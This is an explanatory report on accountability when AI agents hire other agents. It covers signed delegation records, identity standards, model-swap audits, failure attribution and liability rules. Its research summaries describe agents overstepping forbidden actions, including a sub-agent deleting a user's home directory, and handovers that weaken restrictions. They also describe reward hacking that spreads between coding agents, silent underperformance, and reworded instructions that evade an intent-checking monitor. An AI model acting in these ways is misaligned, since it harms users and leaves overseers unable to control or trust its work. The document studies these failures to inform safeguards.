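- A Merkle chain combines the fingerprints of all earlier records into one, pair by pair. This makes it possible to prove that a particular record belongs to the chain without showing all the others. For a chain of eight records, the proof needs only three other fingerprints. Again, only the hired agent's deployer signs.
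- In a co-signed graph, the deployers on both sides sign every link between them. It is a graph because the format can also represent work that branches.

Suppose a thief steals the extraction company's signing key and wants to make a false table look as if the research firm ordered it. With a signed list or a Merkle chain, the thief can copy the fingerprint of one of the firm's real records and sign a link to it. The forgery passes every check because the firm doesn't have to approve the link. With a co-signed graph, the thief would also need the firm's signature.

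| | Signed list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the hired company's key invents a link to the client | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Thief with both companies' keys invents a link | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Average time to check a chain of depth five | 0.024 ms | 0.073 ms | 0.499 ms |

Co-signing should also make it harder for the research firm to deny having hired the extraction company. But the firm's server has to be online to sign, and if it rejects the request or takes too long, the work does not go ahead. Liu and Yu recommend the simpler list when one deployer runs all the agents.

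They also tested the designs on a small working chain. One agent found another through its Agent Card and hired it, and the second agent called a tool and used a language model to write an answer. Over 30 tasks for each design, the average time was 771 milliseconds without records, 826 with the signed list and 813 with the co-signed graph. The list should have been faster than the graph, so the difference is probably due to random variation in the model's speed. On three rented servers in separate Amazon data centres, creating a co-signed record took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0.

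In a further test, the checking software rejected all 27,000 records that Liu and Yu had tampered with. They consider this a test of whether the software follows its own rules, not of how well it would resist new attacks. The deployers in the experiments were separate programs or servers that the researchers controlled. Real companies might be less willing to sign each other's records, especially after something has gone wrong.

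### What valid signatures leave open

Even if every token and record in the research firm's chain is valid, the table could contain wrong figures, just as a file with valid in-toto records could.

The firm would not notice a swapped model either, because the extraction company's signature would look the same. Otsuka and colleagues write that today's login methods check an agent's token or certificate, but not its model, standing instructions or planned next actions. One proposal they discuss would put a fingerprint of the model into the agent's identity document, so that changing the model would invalidate the document. That would help against careless substitution, but the firm would still need proof that the agent had used the fingerprinted model for the twenty studies.

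It is also hard to verify that an instruction has kept its meaning. In Patil's system, a central service that is not a language model signs every handover and can enforce attenuation exactly. To check intent, the service uses keyword rules and a small model that checks whether the new instruction contradicts the original. Training this model on 190 examples from government work raised the share of malicious instructions it caught from 1.7% to 88.3%. But the intent check caught only about 13% of malicious instructions that Patil had carefully reworded to get past it. The system's other checks still limited what an agent could do with a bad instruction.

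This kind of check would have difficulty catching the coordinator's shortened instruction, even though nobody meant any harm. "Extract the method and main result from these studies" leaves out the researcher's request to mark figures that are hard to read, but it doesn't contradict that request.

Agents can also pass on work without passing on a token. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path of authority through a system from the path of information. Once the extraction agent has the scans, it can send them to a cheaper agent elsewhere, which needs no token because it doesn't need access to the library. The cheaper agent returns a table, and the extraction company signs it. All the records are valid and may cover every other handover, but the research firm has no sign that a further agent was involved. The limit on the number of delegations does not prevent this because it applies only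 to the token.

### Whether the existing standards are enough

NIST would like to build on existing identity standards. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposed a demonstration of how those standards could apply to agents. NIST published the paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April, according to the paper's record. It received more than 600 responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November the demonstration was still being planned. The project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and lists a draft project description as a later step.

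In its August post, NIST argued that most of the trouble with agents comes from old mistakes, such as shared passwords and overly broad permissions, and that existing standards provide a foundation for fixing them. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One objected that permissions control what an agent can reach, "but not what the agent does with the permission". Another wrote that an agent can drift away from the original purpose even when every authorisation is valid. A reader from the company Hushmesh called for a new architecture, which the company has been working on.

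An IETF working group on the identity of running programs has adopted a draft close to NIST's position. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Engineers from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta helped write it. The draft is now official work in progress but not yet a standard. In April, Otsuka and colleagues noted that the draft's security section still read "TODO Security".

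People agree less on whether agents need new rules for communicating. In a show of hands at the July meeting, 154 people supported forming a working group on the subject and 51 did not, but 38 thought the proposed scope was right and 124 thought it was wrong. Some participants asked why users of MCP and A2A would switch to something new. Stephen Farrell worried that the authorisation data to be passed around was very complicated, and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely.

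New proposals keep arriving. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two independent proposals named AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version extends OAuth, while Dick Hardt's has gone to another standards body, the OpenID Foundation. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft whose authors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff, makes it easier for agents to log in to outside services on their own behalf. It doesn't cover agents that act for somebody else, as agents in a delegation chain do.

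NIST is probably right that companies could fix the most common problem, shared API keys, now and without a new protocol. The critics have a stronger case when agents work across several companies. As of April, Otsuka and colleagues had found no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace a request back to a person.

Naveed Ihsanullah raised another difficulty at the July meeting. An audit is worthwhile only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent, but agents' sessions end and their credentials expire. The ministry might find a wrong figure a year after receiving the report and need to know which company had been running the extraction agent, whose token would have expired long before.

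## What goes wrong when AI agents work through other agents

A signed record can show which agent handed work to which, but not how the handover affected the work. Laboratory experiments can show that effect, because researchers can read every message and compare the result with a single agent's work on the same task. In most of these experiments, one team ran all the agents, so the experiments resemble the research firm's own system more than a chain across several companies.

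### Restrictions that lose their force

In July 2026 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had access to the whole file system, although the user's request had never authorised that access. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount the case and measure how often agents overstep in ordinary office work. They wrote 600 tasks in which the user wants some preparation done but reserves a further step. For example, an agent is allowed to draft a referral letter but not to fax it, although it has tools for both.

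Single agents, networks of equals and hierarchies of supervisors all received the same tasks. The table gives averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with a forbidden action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Two equals | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Eight equals | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

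The three-level hierarchy has eight workers at the bottom, as many as the largest network of equals, so the number of workers does not explain the difference. A worker in a hierarchy receives only what its supervisors pass on, while an agent in a network of equals can receive the user's request directly. Deeper hierarchies also exchange more messages and use more tools, so the extra levels may not be the only cause.

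Lost instructions explain only part of the overstepping. In the three-level hierarchies, four of the five models took forbidden actions in 15% to 34% of tasks, but the model that judged the transcripts found the user's restriction weakened or missing in at most 9%. Many agents apparently received the restriction and violated it anyway. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost the restriction in about half of the tasks but overstepped in only 1%. When Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the average rate of overstepping across all the hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9%, a risk that a company would not have found by testing Sol alone.

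Xu and colleagues also compared two safeguards. In the first, agents narrowed the permissions they handed on. This prevented every forbidden action, but the agents narrowed permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required. The second checked each action against the user's original request, which it kept outside the chain of agents. It let some forbidden actions through but blocked at most 3.5% of the required ones.

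A restriction can also reach the next agent but lose its force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer agent correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing security approval, a second agent wrote the handover, and a third acted on it. In one example, the handover called the approval "a formality" and the last agent tried to send the document. When the handover left the approval to someone later in the chain, the requirement lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%.

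Putting the full requirement back into 64 weakened handovers cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6%, but the handovers would still have misled anyone else who read them. The failure rates are high partly because Sun and colleagues chose situations, such as a deadline, that put pressure on the requirement. In their longer chains, a single model wrote all the stages in one answer, so the stages were not the work of separate agents.

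Doubts get lost even more easily than restrictions. In a simulated business deal in *EAIR* (2026), the first summary left out the manager's doubt in 137 of 146 cases. In one run, a false report of approval developed over five links. But later links can also correct mistakes. In 60 of the 96 runs where such drift occurred, the system caught it before it reached the customer.

### How much content survives each link

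Williamson's formula for firms, aⁿ, assumes that each of n links preserves the same share a of what it receives. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) makes it possible to check this assumption for AI agents. Six agents in turn rewrote a brief containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task. After the sixth rewrite, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats. A very small model had kept between 61.2% and 81.7%, depending on the format.

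Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well 19 models edited real documents from 52 professions. Each model made a change, such as splitting a set of accounts by category, and then had to reverse it in a separate session. After ten such pairs of edits, which should have left the document unchanged, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models handled almost perfectly.

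The last column of the table is the a that would produce each result if every step lost the same share.

| What the agents passed on | Steps | Kept at the end | Average kept per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, strong model, worst format | 6 | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Facts, small model, best format | 6 | 81.7% | 96.7% |
| Facts, small model, worst format | 6 | 61.2% | 92.1% |
| Documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 80.9% | 98.9% |
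| Documents, GPT 5.4 | 20 | 71.5% | 98.3% |

The strong model, in its worst format, lost 2.7% of the facts in the first rewriting and almost nothing afterwards, while the small model kept losing them. Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format.

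Zeng's agents had instructions to pass on the complete brief, whereas a coordinator that writes a short task for a sub-agent has to decide what to leave out. The instructions probably make the results look better than those of everyday delegation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier version of the telephone game, in which agents had to repeat a message "as accurately as possible".

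A chain of agents can perform much worse when one agent leaves out information that a later one needs. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, split mathematics problems into four stages, each a separate call to the same model. Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of the problems in a single call, 55.5% in four stages when every stage could read the original problem, and 15.0% when each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. Much of the loss came from a stage that listed the quantities in the problem without saying how they were related. In a three-stage version, telling that stage to keep the relationships reduced the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0.

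Lessons that an agent has to work out for itself are even harder to pass on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, used 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played each game eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The notes failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of what the models gained from experience. The rules of every game fit into 300 characters, so the length limit was not the main problem. When the writer of each note could consult the full record of earlier games, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries, as the parties in the ministry's chain do.

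Even a single handoff between agents can lose important information. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2025 to look up facts, either by searching the web themselves or by sending a sub-agent to search. Delegation made little difference for facts the models could have learned in training, but it lowered accuracy on newer facts from 75% to 66%. One delegating model, asked about the book *The Calamity Club*, told its sub-agent to look for a film. In another case, a sub-agent did not report that it could not open a web page, so the delegating model kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

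### Checks that nobody makes

In Lacey v. State Farm, each law firm assumed the other had checked the citations. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found similar behaviour among AI agents. They asked a manager agent and eight coder agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

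All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running that model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a team will do.

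Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and checked whether any agent had done each of three things: tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were rarer in teams than with single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and adjusting for these behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This suggests that responsibility had become diffuse, with each coder looking after its own part. The explanation fits the news recommender less well, because the behaviours consistently accounted for part of that gap only with Opus 4.7.

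Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Teams did best when the manager wrote a safety specification and one coder, the safety lead, had authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of single agents.

The teams had many coders, but each coder was only one link from the manager. A safety lead would also be harder to appoint in a chain that spans companies. The research firm can give one of its own agents authority over every file the firm holds, but not over the extraction company's files.

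### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents may also copy misconduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents working on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

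Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated too, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

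How a client describes success may also matter. With no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A client that accepts any table with eighty complete rows could be sending a similar message.

These agents worked side by side on the same problem, whereas an agent in a chain usually has less to copy. One of Vaid's experiments is closer to a chain. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes mostly did not pass on the habit. The danger is probably greater when a coordinator hires several agents at once and lets them share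 a folder, because if one agent guesses at unreadable figures, the others could come to treat guessing as normal.

### Dishonesty at the top and silence at the bottom

Delegation can also make the person at the top less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to choose a goal for the machine between accuracy and profit, they could profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie, and 12% to 16% were honest.

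When Köbis and colleagues had people give written instructions to agents, people did not always request more cheating from machines than from humans. But machines were much more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and explicit prohibitions usually reduced this without eliminating it. The experiments involved only one step of delegation. In a longer chain, a consultancy could ask its agent for the cheapest acceptable table, and that agent could pass the same goal to another. The last agent could then skip the reading without anyone telling it to.

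An agent may also do poor work without saying so, as OpenAI reported of one of its models in November 2026. A client several links up the chain would be unlikely to notice, because poor work can look like the result of a difficult task.

### Testing for a swapped model

The closest AI counterpart to a contractor's undisclosed swap is a swapped model, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* turns the suspicion of one into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is

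P_service(y | x) = P_advertised(y | x),

meaning that for any prompt x, the service is exactly as likely to give an answer y as the advertised model is.

In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared sets of answers from each service with answers from Meta's published models, and the answers from 11 services differed by more than chance would explain. Some of those services may have compressed the right model to save memory, so the differences do not prove dishonesty.

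*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor runs the advertised model many times on the same prompt, scores these answers and the service's answer by how typical each is of that model, and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. If it runs a different model, the ranks will probably bunch together.

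A dishonest service can make a swap harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. Suppose it swaps 5% of them, and every swapped answer falls in the lowest tenth of the ranks. That tenth will then contain 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5% of the answers instead of 10%. With 100 prompts, the auditor would see 14 or 15 answers there instead of 10, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, the auditor would see about 145 instead of 100, which is very unlikely to be chance. Real swaps would be harder to detect because the substitute's answers would not all fall in the same tenth.

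Honest services can also fail such a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose how varied the answers are and may add hidden instructions, usually without documenting either. A test that compares the service with only one standard set-up can wrongly flag these choices as a swap. Both this method and the rank test require the advertised model's weights, so an outside auditor cannot use them on closed models.

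Testing a supplier in a chain also requires access to its service. The research firm can't send test prompts to the extraction company's supplier unless the extraction company lets it use the account. Even a good result would only show which model probably answered the test prompts, not which one read the twenty scanned studies the week before.

### Finding the agent at fault

If the ministry finds a wrong figure in its report, it will want to know where the mistake came from. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could use the complete log of a failed task to identify the agent at fault and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The models read the log all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

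Results have since improved considerably. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) turn the log into a map of how each agent's output influenced later work, then trace the error back through it. On the same test's automatically designed teams, their method identified the right agent 71.2% of the time and the exact step 55.2%. Better models probably account for much of the progress, because Claude Opus 5 reached 67.2% and 46.4% just by reading the raw log. On teams that people had designed, the method identified the agent only 63.8% of the time and the step 29.3%.

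A newer collection contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted a known error into successful runs and kept the ones that then failed, so they knew what caused each failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests its method only on runs with several agents, because existing methods already find nearly all the errors in single-agent runs. The difficulty of finding errors therefore seems to come largely from having several agents. Real failures may be even harder to trace if they only happen when two mistakes combine, such as an unclear instruction followed by a bad guess.

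An accuracy of 71% is useful to an engineer deciding where to look first, but it is a weak basis for refusing to pay a subcontractor, because the wrong agent would be blamed almost three times in ten. These methods also depend on someone having the whole log. In the research firm's chain, the extraction company has its own agents' log and may not want to share it, especially if it shows that the company was at fault.

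### What is missing

None of these experiments tested a long chain of agents run for profit by different companies. The researchers controlled all the agents, so no deployer had a supplier to hide, a profit margin to protect or a reason to withhold a log. Chains between companies could do worse because of these incentives, or better if each company checks what it buys more carefully than agents check their teammates' work.

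The experiments also didn't measure how often agents disclose that they passed work on or used a model other than the one they were supposed to use. Reports of real incidents, such as the deleted home directory, can't be used to calculate this rate because they leave out the cases nobody noticed. To measure it, researchers would need to compare what each agent did with what it told the agent that hired it, using logs from every company in many chains, including chains where the client was satisfied.

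## Which accountability rules fit AI agents that hire agents

Clients of human contractors have rarely had complete logs either. They have relied on rules that give each party in the chain a reason to do the work properly, and some of these rules suit AI agents better than others.

To compare the rules, suppose a traveller asks an assistant agent to book a flight to Vienna on 5 June. The assistant hires a broker agent to find a cheap fare, and the broker hires a booking agent to buy the ticket. A different company runs each agent. The broker writes the date as "5/6", and the booking agent reads it the American way, with the month first, and buys the traveller a non-refundable €400 ticket for 6 May.

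### Agents own nothing

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that liability cannot deter an AI agent because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A human who books the wrong flight, by contrast, may lose money or future work. *Agentic AI Part II*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that an AI agent also cannot pay damages or appear in court.

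The best reply is that deployers have to bear the duties. American law seems to be moving this way, though Frankfurt Kurnit considers the question unsettled. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) describes a California statute that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Under such a rule, the booking company could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody there had told the agent to choose May.

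Deployers can be short of money too. The booking company might be one programmer with rented servers and €100 in the bank. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever accepts a task should first put a deposit in escrow, where neither side can withdraw it until the job is settled. A client who disputes the result within a set period deposits a matching sum, and if software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides. A €400 deposit would cover the wrong ticket, but a company with 1,000 open bookings would have €400,000 in escrow.

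### Seven rules from human contracting

A rule for human contractors can fail with AI agents if nobody loses anything by breaking it, software cannot check compliance, or applying it takes too long when there are thousands of handovers an hour.

| Rule | Who has something to lose | Can software check it? | Does it work at thousands of handovers an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before passing work on | The deployer that passes it on without permission | Only when the next agent needs access | Only as general permission given in advance |
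| Naming who or what did the work | The deployer, if the name leads to one | The signature, but usually not the model behind it | Yes |
| Passing down the same duties | Every deployer that accepted them | Limits on money and access, but hardly care or judgement | Yes |
| Liability of the party that delegated | The delegating deployer | There is little to check until something goes wrong | Yes, but losses can build up fast |
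| Audit rights | The deployer under audit | Whether records match, but not whether any are missing | Yes, if people read only a sample |
| A named responsible person | The person, who may have little control | Only that there is a name | Only for limits and settings |
| Exclusion after failure | The deployer, unless it returns under a new name | Yes, against a shared list | Yes |

**Permission.** Some human chains already require permission for every new party, as GDPR Article 28 does for personal data. If the assistant company's agents made 3,000 handovers an hour and a person spent ten seconds on each, approving one hour's handovers would take more than eight hours. One existing login standard sends such requests to the user's phone, but Otsuka and colleagues conclude that it cannot keep up with autonomous agents. The traveller would have to give general permission in advance, for example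 by setting a spending limit and a list of approved companies. Software can enforce these limits through attenuation when the next agent needs access to something, but not when it only receives text to work on.

Software can attach a name to every handover, but the name is useful only if it can be traced to whoever deployed the agent. Hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once under one identity. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes law professor Jonathan Zittrain's warning that agents could end up like "space junk" if nobody can tell who set them up or how to turn them off.

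Agents can pass the same duties down a chain more reliably than people can, because software can copy every term exactly. If the companies had agreed to write dates in the format 2027-06-05, the booking agent would not have had to guess. An instruction such as "choose a convenient flight" is harder to enforce at any link, because software cannot easily check whether an agent followed it. The companies also need to accept the terms beforehand, since sending a clause to an agent may not bind its owner.

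**Holding the delegating party liable** depends least on honesty about the chain. The traveller has to show only that the ticket is for the wrong day, and can leave the companies to work out who hired whom. The rule also adds no work to handovers that go well. The danger is that an AI agent can repeat one fault very quickly. If the booking agent makes 3,000 bookings an hour and gets one date in a thousand wrong, it produces three wrong tickets and €1,200 in losses each hour. If a faulty update makes it misread every date, the losses reach €1.2 million in an hour. The company would need insurance, or a cap on how much its agents can spend before somebody checks.

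**Audit rights.** Auditing agents could be much cheaper than auditing freelancers, because software can compare every record while a person reads a 1% sample, or 30 handovers an hour. Neither will find unrecorded handovers. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility into communication between agents, so many deployers would have little to show an auditor.

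**A named responsible person.** *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that one person already cannot supervise a single agent working at machine speed, yet must also answer for every agent it creates. That person can still reasonably answer for the spending limits, the choice of suppliers and a way to stop the agents, but cannot honestly claim to have read 3,000 bookings an hour. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person without real control is in the chain only to absorb liability. A responsible person needs power comparable to that of the safety lead in an earlier experiment, who improved teams of AI agents and had authority to change any file.

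Exclusion can work through a shared blocklist that agents check before every handover. A ban should cover the company that deploys the booking agent, because banning only the agent achieves little if the company can offer a copy under another name. The company can change its own name too, but it then loses its good record along with the bad one. Good records can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can build one by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Automatic bans after a failure will sometimes hit the wrong company, because even good methods for finding the agent at fault often pick the wrong one. Otsuka and colleagues warn that employees whose agents fail a strict identity check may carry on through unapproved channels, where nobody keeps logs.

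### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain, nobody can reasonably expect the user to audit an agent several links away. They propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed by contract at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority.

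A firebreak between the broker and the booking agent would require the broker company either to guarantee the ticket or to have its agent ask the traveller before going on. If the company guaranteed the ticket, it would owe the whole €400 even if the booking agent alone had misread the date. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

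Which option is better depends on the stakes. If p is the chance of a mistake, L the loss and c the cost of interrupting the user, guaranteeing the work is cheaper when

pL < c.

If one booking in 1,000 goes wrong and interrupting the traveller costs them €1 in time and annoyance, the broker company should guarantee any ticket under €1,000 and ask the traveller before booking a more expensive one. Guaranteeing a €400 ticket costs the company €0.40 on average, which it can add to the price.

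The company pays for the guarantee, while the traveller is the one interrupted by requests for approval. A company that minimised only its own costs would therefore ask about everything and treat each "yes" as a release from liability. The contract should make the guarantee the normal option for small purchases and limit each approval to what the traveller could see. For example, approving "one flight to Vienna" without being shown the date should not count as approving a flight on 6 May.

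### Splitting work until each piece can be verified

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can precisely verify the result. If the task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting it until an available check, such as an automated test, can verify each piece.

A flight booking is easy to split into parts that software can check. Comparing the date, price, passenger name and refund terms with the airline's confirmation would have caught the wrong month. The table of eighty studies from the ministry's report is harder to split this way. For each study, the research firm could request a figure, the sentence that contains it and the page number, instead of "the main result". A program could then check that the sentence appears on that page and includes the figure. This would expose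 an invented number whether a person or a chatbot had supplied it, so the firm would depend less on disclosure of AI use. It would not show whether the agent had chosen the study's main result or a minor one.

Some work cannot be split this way. The ministry wanted to know whether bus routes help villagers find jobs, and verifying each of the eighty rows would not verify the answer to that question. Splitting also creates more handovers, each of which can lose information, as happened when separate stages of work on a mathematics problem had no access to the original question. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine tasks, the negotiation and checking may take more effort than the task justifies, and would let agents skip them.

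### RAILS and the signed obligation

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a system for deciding whether an agent did what it promised. Both work for the company Evolutionairy AI. They start from a gap in consumer protection. A card payment can be reversed if a shop cheats, but the traveller's airline sold exactly the ticket that the booking agent ordered. The payment was valid and the seller honest, so there is nothing for the card company to reverse.

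Under RAILS, the parties sign an obligation before work begins that states the task, what counts as success, and how strong the evidence of success must be. If an agent passes on part of the work, it signs a new obligation with the agent it hires. Each obligation gets its own verdict, which goes into a lasting record for each agent. A delegating agent's record also reflects its choice of delegate and the terms it set.

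de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's example is a shipping agent with a limit on fees. It hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier agent, which reserves a port slot at a price above the limit. The port did nothing wrong and the reservation is practically irreversible. Without separate obligations, it is unclear whether the fault belongs to the carrier that overspent, the broker that chose it or the agent that started the chain.

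In the traveller's case, the first two obligations would state 5 June and the third "5/6", so the signed records would show where the date became ambiguous. The broker's unclear terms would then count against its record, even though another company's agent bought the ticket.

RAILS ranks evidence by how hard it is to fake. An agent's unsigned report is the weakest, followed by a report the agent has signed. A witness's signature and a receipt from a disinterested outside system are both stronger than a signed report, but neither outranks the other. Records from protected hardware are stronger still, and mathematical proofs are the strongest. A check that relies on anything below the agreed minimum does not count. If the minimum is an outside receipt, the booking agent's message "booked as requested" would not count, but the airline's confirmation would. Low-stakes jobs get one automatic check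 and immediate payment, while the riskiest get several checks, a human reviewer, delayed payment and a full deposit.

The tests support the decision to ignore agents' own reports. Nine language models judged made-up software jobs and accepted between 0% and 96.7% of the defective ones that came with only the agent's own report, depending on the model. The four models that accepted none also rejected at least half of the good work. The good and bad reports were worded alike, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. RAILS accepted no defective work in these tests, but that follows from its rule about weak evidence and does not show that it is good at finding defects. When the only sign of a defect was an informal note, it neither accepted nor rejected the work.

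RAILS has the same limits as any contract. If the assistant agent had written the wrong date into the first obligation, every later check would have approved a ticket for that date, unless the traveller had caught the mistake before signing. Like other signed records, RAILS does not detect secret handovers. But a booking company that used a fourth company's agent without disclosing it would still be bound by the obligation it had signed, including any payment it owed.

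*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) similarly proposes that an agent be liable for violations by the agent it hires, and that its audit trail record the delegation. It also rates a whole chain by its weakest agent, so a highly rated broker could not raise the rating of a chain that includes an unqualified booking agent. The chain's rating is reliable only if it covers every agent, because a hidden agent could be weaker than all the rated ones.

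### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Suppose a court would blame the broker company and the booking company equally, one for writing "5/6" and the other for guessing. The loss is €400, and the booking company has only €100.

If the first deployer is liable, the traveller claims €400 from the assistant company, the only one of the three companies the traveller has a contract with. Tomašev and colleagues describe how the loss then moves down the chain of contracts. The assistant company claims it from the broker company, which claims what it can from the booking company.

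If each deployer is liable for its own link in the chain, the traveller has to find the two companies at fault and claim €200 from each. The booking company can afford only €100 of its share.

Under joint liability, the traveller can demand the full €400 from any of the three companies, and they divide it among themselves afterwards.

| Rule | The traveller claims from | The traveller gets back | The broker company loses | The booking company loses |
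|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deployer liable | The assistant company | €400 | €300 | €100 |
| Each liable for its own link | The broker and booking companies | €300 | €200 | €100 |
| Joint liability | Any of the three | €400 | €300 | €100 |

The assistant company avoids a loss in these cases only if its claims succeed. If its contract with the broker company caps what the broker owes at a €5 fee, the assistant company bears €395 of the loss under the first rule, and would probably read the next broker's terms more carefully. Under joint liability, the traveller can still claim the full €400 from the broker company, because the traveller never agreed to the cap. The last row also assumes that the broker company must cover the €100 that the booking company cannot pay. Some legal systems might leave that €100 with whoever paid the traveller.

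If each company answers only for its own link, none is liable for another's mistake, which seems fair, but the traveller has to work out who was at fault despite seeing the least of the chain. The rule also rewards secrecy, since a booking company that had used an undisclosed fourth agent could blame that agent's owner and leave the traveller to find them.

Joint liability protects the traveller best, but a small broker might have to pay in full for a mistake by a company it did not choose. First-deployer liability is probably the best default for ordinary customers, because they know whom to ask and the assistant company can spread the cost over thousands of bookings. Joint liability would be a useful backup when the first deployer has gone bankrupt. Cheong and colleagues also suggest helping the injured party by shifting the burden of proof to a defendant that controls the relevant evidence.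 The broker company would then have to produce its logs or accept the blame.

### Records, approvals and labels

Detailed records can expose private data and trade secrets. The agents may need the traveller's passport number to book the flight, and perhaps a medical reason for an aisle seat. The broker company may not want the assistant company to know which booking service it uses.

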